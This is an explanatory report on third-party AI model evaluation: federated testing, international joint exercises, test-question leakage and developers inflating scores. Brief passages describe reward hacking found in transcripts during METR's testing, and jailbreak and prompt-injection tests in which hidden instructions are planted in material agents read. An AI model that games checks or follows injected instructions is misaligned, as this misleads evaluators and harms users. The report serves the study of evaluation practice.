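Supporters of federated testing want to end this shortage of qualified outside testers. Universities, non-profits, security companies and government institutes would test the same models, each with its own staff and computers, and would share enough rules to make their results comparable.

In a talk described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, objected to a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She argued that outsiders could offer more depth, breadth and independence. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, accepts part of this argument and lists confirmation of a company's claims, independent methods and extra expertise as reasons to bring in outsiders.

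### What more testers add

No single institution employs experts in everything that a frontier model might do. For example, government institutes from several countries tested models in ten languages in 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes errors that only a local reader would catch. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay translation used a neutral word for "copy", so the request no longer sounded harmful. Another prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the poem had been free to copy in Canada since 2016.

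Having more testers also makes it more likely that one will catch what another misses. If two testers each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if half of each tester's misses come from a bug in software they share, both will miss it about 11% of the time. Common methods make results comparable, but supporters of federated testing have to balance that benefit against the greater chance that all the testers will be wrong in the same way.

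The political argument is that no single government or company could stop the testing. When the US government's testing body stopped publishing its research, testers elsewhere could still publish theirs. This protection is limited because all of these testers need access to models from the same few developers. A company that refuses access to everyone can stop a federation from testing its models as easily as it can stop a single institute.

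### Three joint exercises

The best evidence on whether separate institutes can get matching results comes from a network that nine countries and the European Union set up in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members have run three joint exercises. One to three institutes led each part, and others contributed to the design and analysis. The members wanted to compare methods rather than judge models, so their disagreements are more informative than the scores.

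**November 2024.** The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The American institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these results:

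| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 score (F1) | Prompts for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5% | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

On the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their first results still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that their software differed in how it picked out the model's final answer and how much text it let the model write. Once they had fixed this, the share of answers that Singapore marked wrong fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, which means that most of the model's apparent mistakes in Singapore's first run were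 testing errors.

On the reading test, the American team scored almost ten points higher than the British team because it had spent more time improving its prompts. Neither team had made an error, so debugging could not close this gap. Each score fairly measured how the model performed with that team's prompts, but a reader who saw only one score would not know how much the prompts had mattered.

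In February 2025, Singapore and Japan led tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). The members prepared more than 6,000 new translations of the prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages with Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

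The exercise revealed more about graders than about differences between institutes. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the grades. They disagreed with the grades for 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement was over answers that gave a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway, which the third model graded as acceptable because of the warning.

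Japan's results show how one-sided these errors could be. Both models answered one set of 400 Japanese prompts, and the human reviewers judged 111 of the 800 answers unacceptable. The automated grader caught 52 of those and flagged none of the acceptable answers. If ten institutes had relied on that grader, they would all have overstated the models' safety, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm the result.

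Human reviewers were not a perfect standard either. Korea's four reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply, and the same reviewer could change their mind on a second reading. The Japanese reviewers could see the automated grades while they worked, which may have influenced them. The network separated the two sets of grades in its next exercise.

The UK led a cybersecurity part, running Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and on a private French test. It used Inspect, and the other members examined the logs with the same tool. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on prompts and software in advance saved time compared with the November exercise.

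In July 2025, the third exercise moved on to agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers disagreed with one automated grader on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with another on 23% to 41%. These rates were higher than in the February exercise, though the models and tasks had changed.

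Local knowledge again affected how the institutes interpreted the scores. When attackers hid malicious instructions in material that an agent was reading, one model seemed safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model was simply worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, in which case it would become less safe as its Farsi improved.

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They tested two open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of challenges. At first, both models had the same tools, ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

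Most of these changes mattered less than the institutes had expected. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect in their main statistical analysis, and doubling the token limit brought almost no extra successes. One model did worse when the testers made its output more random. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. These results are encouraging for federated testing because they suggest that small differences between testers need not ruin a comparison. But the institutes compared settings rather than each other, so the exercise does not show how closely three separate teams would agree.

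It also exposed faults in the tasks. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and four of one model's ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, though some of those attempts might have failed anyway. Testers in three countries who run the same faulty task will get the same wrong answer, and someone has to read the transcripts to notice the fault.

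### What has to be common

NAAIMES drew on this experience in its first guidance for outside testers, which it completed in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) separates how a model produces its answers from how testers score them. Testers who want to compare models should always score them by the same criteria, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on their purpose. A test of how well one prompt works on different models needs a fixed prompt, while a test of what each model can do at its best may need a different prompt for each. Under this guidance, testers should state which of the two they are measuring, though this does not fully solve the fairness problem that a central facility faces.

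The rules on record-keeping are stricter. Testers should keep full transcripts of the model's answers and the automated grader's decisions, along with the exact version of the model, the test code and all settings. They should also record which company hosted the model, because two hosts can run the same model with different limits or in a compressed form that performs worse. Another institute can then look for the cause of a disagreement, as the three institutes did in 2024.

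Like AISI, the network wants testers to use separate questions for tuning and scoring. Its rule of thumb is to explore with two to five questions, use 70% to 80% of the set to improve prompts, and save the rest for the final score. The network also considers it good practice to write down and approve the plan before receiving the model, which makes it harder to choose a favourable method after seeing the results.

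This guidance covers automated tests that use existing sets of questions. It excludes uplift studies and tests of agents, safeguards and propensities, which are much of what matters most for safety. The network plans to cover agents next. Its members also have to decide how much to publish. Canada's institute argues for openness about aims and methods, but would withhold dangerous data and details of successful jailbreaks. In an earlier summary of open questions, AISI noted that a common report template could be useful but that tests vary widely, so it was still undecided how flexible the template should be.

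Testers also need comparable access. If one tester receives a model without refusals and another can use only the public product, they are testing different systems even if they ask the same questions. Good records will reveal the difference, but the developer has to offer both testers the same version to remove it.

### Tools and standards

Four existing projects each supply part of a common method.

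Inspect is common testing software that sends tasks to a model, handles errors and records the results. Testers can swap in a different model, set of tasks or scoring method without rebuilding the rest. It comes with many public benchmarks. For the third joint exercise, UK AISI proposed code that would convert each model's messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard format. Testers still have to choose the prompts, budget and scoring rules, so two testers can both use Inspect and get results that aren't comparable.

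AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside testers' work, which a tester can cite when negotiating with a developer. It is named after the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations that planned to release a new standard at its public launch, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. A standard from testers cannot oblige a developer to give them access. Two testers working under acceptable conditions could also still choose different tasks and harnesses.

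**OpenAI's playbook** links the harness to the claim that a tester wants to make. In OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, the company recommends the following:

- To find out what a model can do at its best, use the strongest harness that a capable user might plausibly build.
- To compare models, fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness or a small set chosen in advance.
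- To test safeguards, use the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount with a stated budget.

Token budgets can greatly change test results. On one of UK AISI's cyber ranges, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the higher limit. In the 2025 joint exercise, weaker models had gained almost nothing when the limit was doubled. Tests that use a budget set for one generation of models may therefore underestimate the next, so the members of a federation would have to keep revising the budget together.

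OpenAI also asks testers to explain how they checked for distortions, such as broken tasks, refusals or "reward hacking", in which a model gets credit through a shortcut. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the first results suggested the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, and METR's estimate fell to about 6 hours once it stopped counting them. Two testers with the same scores could have reached estimates that differed by a factor of two if only one had read the transcripts.

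The playbook does not settle how outsiders should test for misalignment or other propensities. It also comes from OpenAI, whose own models are under test. OpenAI asks outsiders who test its models' abilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its agent software. This is reasonable because many customers use Codex, but if every developer asks for its own software, testers will have less time for a shared harness.

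*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers published results from many sources and puts them in one format. Each card shows who reported a score, which settings are missing, how well the benchmark is documented and whether different reports conflict. The system assigns no grades or pass marks, and it cannot recover a setting that nobody published.

The team applied it to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models, and the findings show how far public testing is from a working federation. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for random variation.

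Readers usually cannot find out why scores differ, because 96.5% of the results were missing at least one basic setting. Where both a developer and an outside tester had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers had published none of the basic settings. The outside testers had published 16.6% of them on average, which was too little for someone else to repeat most of their work.

### Who would pay the testers

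Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that a tester that depends on fees from one developer has a reason to please it, while charitable funding is unpredictable and too small for the task. It proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing the founding members together. This would weaken the tie between a tester and any one company, but the money would still come from the industry, so the testers' independence would depend heavily on who chose them.

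Under a proposal from May 2026, developers, governments and donors would all fund non-profit testers, ideally with separate organisations for fields such as coding, biosecurity and cybersecurity. No tester would depend on a single funder, and developers would have no seats on its board. The proposal's author had worked on OpenAI's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 tasks, and had noticed that companies ran different subsets of the tasks. Anthropic had used 489 for one model, while OpenAI regularly used 477.

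Under this plan, a developer would give the testers API access to a nearly finished model at least a week before release. The testers would run a standard harness, plus the developer's own if it wished, and publish both scores at launch. But a week is too short for UK AISI's most thorough testing, which takes several weeks of intensive work. The developer would also tell the testers which evaluations it wanted, so it could avoid an embarrassing one. The author concedes that companies may have little reason to join, and suggests that governments and large businesses could require outside tests before signing contracts.

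In February 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute approved Scale AI as an outside tester. Developers could go to Scale instead of waiting for the government to test their models. This offered a way to do more testing without hiring more government staff.

In June 2025 the institute became CAISI, and the government later arranged to test several developers' models itself. Also in June 2025, Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. This happened within four months of the government choosing Scale as an independent tester, which shows why approval cannot be permanent. A federation could send the models of Meta and its rivals to other testers, but a system that relied on Scale alone would have had to find a replacement.

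### When the data cannot move

"Federated evaluation" also has a narrower technical meaning, in which a model travels to data that cannot leave its owner. Medicine has an obvious need for it, because hospitals hold the patient records that would make the best tests but often cannot share them. MedPerf, an open platform from the engineering consortium MLCommons, works roughly as follows:

1. A committee defines the medical task, the format of the data and the method of scoring.
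2. The model's owner packages it with the software it needs to run.
3. Each hospital puts its own records into the common format, then downloads the model and runs it on its own computers.
4. The hospital checks the results and sends back the scores, while the records stay where they are.

Researchers used MedPerf in a 2022 competition for models that outline brain tumours on scans, and tested the entries at hospitals on several continents. Testing at many hospitals can expose brittleness like that of the AI for detecting collapsed lungs, which a central facility might miss if it had only one collection of scans. The hospitals still have to label their scans consistently, or a difference in a model's results between two sites could come from the doctors' labelling rather than the model.

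The same approach could let a biology laboratory or an intelligence agency test a frontier model on material it cannot release. However, the packaged model includes its weights. The owner of a small medical model may be willing to send copies to thirty hospitals, but a frontier developer would be giving every site its most valuable asset, and each site would need enough computing power to run the model. If the developer offers an API instead, sites have to send their sensitive material to the developer's servers, which the method is meant to avoid. The problem largely disappears for open-weight models, since any site with suitable computers can already run a copy where it keeps its data.

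## Whether secret test questions last longer in one place

Secret test questions may leak each time outside testers send them to a developer's servers. Keeping the questions at one central facility is safer than giving copies of the same set to many testers, but this argument for centralizing is much weaker if each tester writes its own questions.

### How questions reach training data

Publication is the simplest way for test questions to get into training data. Developers train on nearly all the text they can find, so they may include a publicly downloadable test without intending to. Filtering out known tests is not enough, because other people copy public questions into new datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out. Developers may also have trained a model on a test's source material before anyone wrote the test. Test writers often draw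 on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and developers train on the same sites.

Online discussion is harder to filter, because a forum post can give away a solution without quoting the question. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from open-source software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that people use and discuss both the benchmark and the projects so widely that developers struggle to keep them out of training.

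Even unpublished questions can leak when testers use them, because the developer of a closed model may later train on the questions it receives. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a review of published research on closed models, warned that this could contaminate a model even if its original training data was clean. Testers normally send the questions without the answers, so the developer would still have to work those out.

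### How much a leak raises a score

If a model answers every leaked question correctly, its score is:

observed score = c + (1 − c) × a

Here c is the share of questions that have leaked and a is the model's true ability, the share it would get right without the leak. A model with a true ability of 40% scores 52% if 20% of the questions have leaked. Weak models gain the most. The same leak raises the score of a model with a true ability of 10% to 28%, but raises the score of one with a true ability of 90% only to 92%.

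How dangerous a leak is depends on the test. A leaked test of hacking ability makes a model seem more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. If a developer's training data includes the prompts from a test of refusals, the model may seem safer than it is.

The formula gives the largest effect a leak can have, because it assumes that models score 100% on leaked questions, and models do not remember everything they have seen. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect using 2,048 newly written programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the correct one from the question. Singh trained pairs of models, giving one the answers to half the tasks and the other the answers to the rest, and then tested both on all the tasks. Models scored about 25% on tasks whose answers they had not seen, as expected from guessing, and between 3.2 and 10.7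 points higher on tasks whose answers they had seen. The size of the gain depends on Singh's training settings, so it cannot be used to correct scores on other tests.

Leaks in real models can be much larger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four Chinese base models, meaning models that have been through only the first and longest stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. One reproduced a typing error from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer. They then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong.

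| Base model | Share of HumanEval (a coding test) leaked | Average score on 20 tests | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. But the adjusted scores are not estimates of ability, since a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. ERNIE's adjusted score on HumanEval was below 4%, although it solved every problem the researchers did not count as leaked.

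Its results on GSM8K, the school maths test, show how hard it is to recover the true figure. ERNIE scored 91%, and 80% of the questions had leaked. The formula assumes that a model answers every leaked question correctly, which would put ERNIE's true ability at about 56%. But ERNIE got some leaked questions wrong and about 86% of the others right. The 86% may be too high, because the strict matching rule could have failed to detect other leaks.

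### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it about 18 months later. In each task, a model must fix a real software fault, and hidden tests check the fix. Three experts had reviewed each candidate task before the release. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress.

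OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a detail missing from the instructions, such as a function name, and so rejected working fixes. The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, which suggests that a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%.

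OpenAI then checked for leaks by giving GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to try to elicit them from three other models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only one task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the problem and the fix, including line numbers.

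The two faults made each other worse. One task's hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that was not in the instructions. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of the software had introduced this setting. A better programmer without that memory could have failed the task.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI found fewer signs that the new test's tasks had leaked, and no model could recite a complete fix. Scores on the public part still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Secrecy would not have fixed the faulty tasks, which were the test's main problem.

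Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can look for leaks by writing a new version of an old test and comparing the model's scores on the two. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions, called GSM1k, but the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop.

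More recent models have done worse on altered tests than on the originals. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared 89 coding tasks with modified versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the modified tasks were harder. There is stronger evidence of a leak from a music task. When asked to list the instructions for writing a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden grading rules.

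### One holder or twenty

Suppose each organisation that holds a test has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, and leaks are independent. If twenty organisations hold copies of the same test, the chance that at least one leaks it in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the twenty hold different tests of equal size, the chance of at least one leak is still about 33%, but each leak exposes only a twentieth of the questions.

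| Arrangement | Chance of any leak in a year | Expected share of questions lost |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 2% |
| Twenty holders of the same test | 33% | 33% |
| Twenty holders of different tests | 33% | 2% |

The danger therefore comes from copying. At these rates, a single holder's test has an even chance of lasting 34 years, while the copied test has an even chance of leaking within two. Giving each holder a different test spreads the risk, because twenty holders would usually lose one test or none, whereas a single holder that leaks loses everything.

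The 2% figure is only an illustration, and a central facility may face a higher risk because a single store of valuable secrets attracts attackers. Its risk would have to reach 33% a year before it did worse than twenty holders with copies of the same test. But if the twenty holders each had a different test, a central facility storing all of them could expect to lose more tests than they would as soon as its risk rose above 2%.

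A central facility that tests models through APIs also reveals its questions to the developers. If it sends the same questions to five developers, six organisations have had them, and the yearly risk is about 11% at the same rate. A developer that trains on the questions mainly distorts its own scores, so the facility might still get fair results for the other four. Spreading the tests among more organisations gives little protection against this, because twenty testers would send twenty sets of questions to the same five companies. Either arrangement needs a reliable non-logging guarantee or a way to hide the questions from the company that hosts the model.

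Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so testers could share a small set of questions and keep the rest to themselves. If a fifth of each tester's questions were shared by all twenty testers, each could expect to lose about 8% of its questions a year. An unusual gap between a model's scores on the shared and private questions would also be a sign that the shared ones had leaked.

### FrontierMath

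Whether test questions stay secret also depends on what the people holding them could gain from using them. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very difficult maths problems. It did not disclose at the time that OpenAI had paid for the set, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose this. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to it.

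*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that Epoch AI should have been more open. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study most of a test that its competitors had never seen. Epoch AI said in a reply on LessWrong that it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material.

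The held-out problems make it possible to look for signs of a leak. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, the hardest. Epoch AI compared scores on these problems with scores on the held-out ones in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it did not |
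|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. A leak would produce the opposite result. Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results, and neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant.

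This is evidence against large leaks, but it doesn't rule out small ones. With only 53 held-out solutions in the easier tiers, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more about one time in five. By the formula, a leak of about 17% of the problems would raise a score from 42% to 52%, the gap that Epoch AI found and considered compatible with chance. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may also be easier for these models, which would hide a modest leak.

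After trouble with the API, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so all the Tier 4 problems, including the held-out ones, passed through OpenAI's servers, though the official solutions did not.

Secrecy also limits who can look for mistakes. Epoch AI had started an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath by May 2026, about a year and a half after the set was announced. In June it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. More readers might have caught some of the errors sooner, but publishing questions doesn't guarantee their quality, since about 30% of the tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro were also broken.

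### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST has kept test material secret for much longer. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* reports that its 2006 test used photographs developers had not seen. The current series began in 2017, and its main track had tested more than 350 algorithms by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

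A developer sends NIST a compiled program, without the source code, and NIST runs it on its own computers. Under the rules in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) (Ongoing) Still Face 1:1 Verification* (Grother and Ngan, 2017), the program may not contact any outside server or write data anywhere else. If NIST catches a program trying to do either, it can stop all of that organisation's tests and delete its reports. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) adds that NIST supplies no training photographs. NIST sends out some images so developers can check that their software works, but these may not resemble the test images.

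Even if the photographs stay secret, a developer that could submit a new version every day would learn which changes raised its score and could tune its software to those photographs. NIST therefore accepts only one submission every four months from each developer in its main tracks.

A leak of a given size also does less damage to a larger test. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) reported in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that one of NIST's datasets contained 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. A leak of a thousand photographs would affect about 0.004% of that dataset, while a leak of five problems from FrontierMath's original Tier 4 would affect more than 10% of the tier.

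NIST also replaces its material. In 2019 it dropped the police photographs it had used for two years and adopted a set with more reliable labels (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1*). Measured error rates fell substantially because the old labels had counted some correct answers as mistakes. The change could have made old and new results impossible to compare, but NIST had copies of the software and could run it on the new photographs.

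NIST's record supports using a central facility only where the facility can hold both the test and the software being tested. Face recognition developers are willing to hand over a compiled program, but a frontier developer would have to hand over its model's weights. If the model stays with its developer, the facility loses the protection that comes from holding the software, which has done the most to keep NIST's photographs secret.

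### Replacing the questions

Test designers can also plan for leaks. Many publish some questions for developers to practise on, keep others private, and often update the set, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A model that does much better on the public questions has probably memorised some of them. As FrontierMath shows, the private part has to be large to reveal a small leak. Testers should divide the questions at random, so that neither part is easier.

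People who publish test questions can protect them with a password or add a canary string, a unique run of characters that lets developers find the questions and remove them from their training data. The string only works if developers cooperate, and it fails if someone copies the questions without it.

Replacing a test regularly limits how long a leak matters. If twenty organisations shared a test and replaced it every three months, each version would have about a 10% chance of leaking before it was replaced, at the earlier rate of 2% a year for each organisation. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, two public benchmarks that Singh describes, regularly add recent questions for this reason. A realistic test range is much harder to replace. UK AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, so replacing it every three months would require several teams working at once.

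Software can generate new versions more cheaply, but changing the wording is not enough. In Singh's experiment, models that had seen the answers still gained 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded questions and 2.8 to 5.6 points on restructured ones, because the correct answers had stayed the same. A generated question also needs a new answer, and someone has to check that the answer is right and that the question is as hard as the original.

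Another option is to ask questions that nobody has answered. In September 2026 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 significant maths problems that were still unsolved in August, according to its *AI in math* page. There were therefore no answers to leak, though people and AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems. As of October 29, every model Epoch AI had tested had a published training cut-off before the first solution. Later models may train on the published proofs, so Epoch AI will have to treat the solved problems as leaked and find new ones.

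## How developers can influence their own scores

Even a test made of questions that nobody has answered can give an inflated score, because the developer often decides how many versions of a model to try, how to run the test and which results to report. There are good technical reasons for some of these choices, but they can still make a model look more capable or safer than it is, and outsiders rarely know enough to correct for them.

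### Trying many versions

Every test score contains some luck. Suppose a developer trains 27 equally good versions of a model, and random noise moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 2 standard deviations, or 4 points, too high. A rival that tests only one version gets no such gain on average.

| Versions tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | False gain if the noise is 2 points |
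|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

The table assumes that the noise in each version's score is independent, but versions of one model tend to fail the same questions. If the noise in any two versions' scores has a correlation of r, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) estimated this correlation for one family of models at 0.46 or 0.92, depending on whether a large test's questions or its subject areas were treated as the random sample. The gain from 27 versions would then be about 2.9 or 1.1 points instead of 4.

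Readers of a leaderboard do not know how many versions of a model a developer tried, so they cannot subtract the resulting gain in score. Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden versions a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being good evidence. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, 391 of 394 claims that one model was better than its neighbour lacked statistical support, even assuming nobody had tried extra versions.

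### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. The website resembles a centralized testing facility because it applies the same method to every model, but it measures what people like rather than what is safe.

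*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some developers had entered many unreleased versions under false names, seen the scores and published only the one they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the platform's separate ranking for models that read images. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no private entries from academic laboratories.

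To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped heavily, so the 17-point gap was noise, but a developer that could choose would still have published the higher score. They then entered two different release candidates of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Those margins barely overlapped, so some of that gap was probably real.

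Private entries also give developers data, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the platform's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it had mainly learned what this kind of test rewards.

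Arena, which runs the platform, disputed much of this. It said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere, an AI company with its own models in the ranking, test nine unreleased models in 2025. Many of the study's researchers work for Cohere and disclose this. Arena also pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with answers judged by a model, so the training experiment did not measure scores on the live platform.

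The main dispute was over how much developers gain by choosing among versions. The study's simulation is a weak part of its case, since the text reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed, and that the simulation confuses lucky scores with real differences between versions. Arena's analysis put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, enough to turn an even contest into a win rate of about 52%. That gain then shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

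Arena is right that new votes remove luck, but developers still gain an advantage by choosing the version whose style voters like best. Arena considers letting them make this choice a useful service. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply avoided the main issue, which was that developers could enter dozens of models, publish the best score and quietly withdraw the rest.

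A safety test with similar rules would have a more serious problem. If a company submits 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest recorded failures, it partly selects for a model whose failures the test cannot detect. Rerunning the same test would miss those failures again and give another low count.

Arena's own rules allowed developers to gain this advantage. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. They also recommended that it show all developers' models to voters fairly, retire models evenly and announce which ones it retires.

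The rules in force in April 2026, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let a developer test several versions privately and withdraw them. However, Arena now lists retired models publicly and marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release.

A central facility can at least count the versions a developer submits, and could publish the count with the score. In a federation, a developer could send nine different versions to each of three testers, and no tester would know about all 27 unless the testers kept a shared register. If the developer runs the test itself, outsiders have no record of the discarded versions.

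### Changing the harness

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task coding benchmark, but they ran it in different ways. Anthropic also changed its method between models.

| Model | Tasks | Runs averaged | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | – | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
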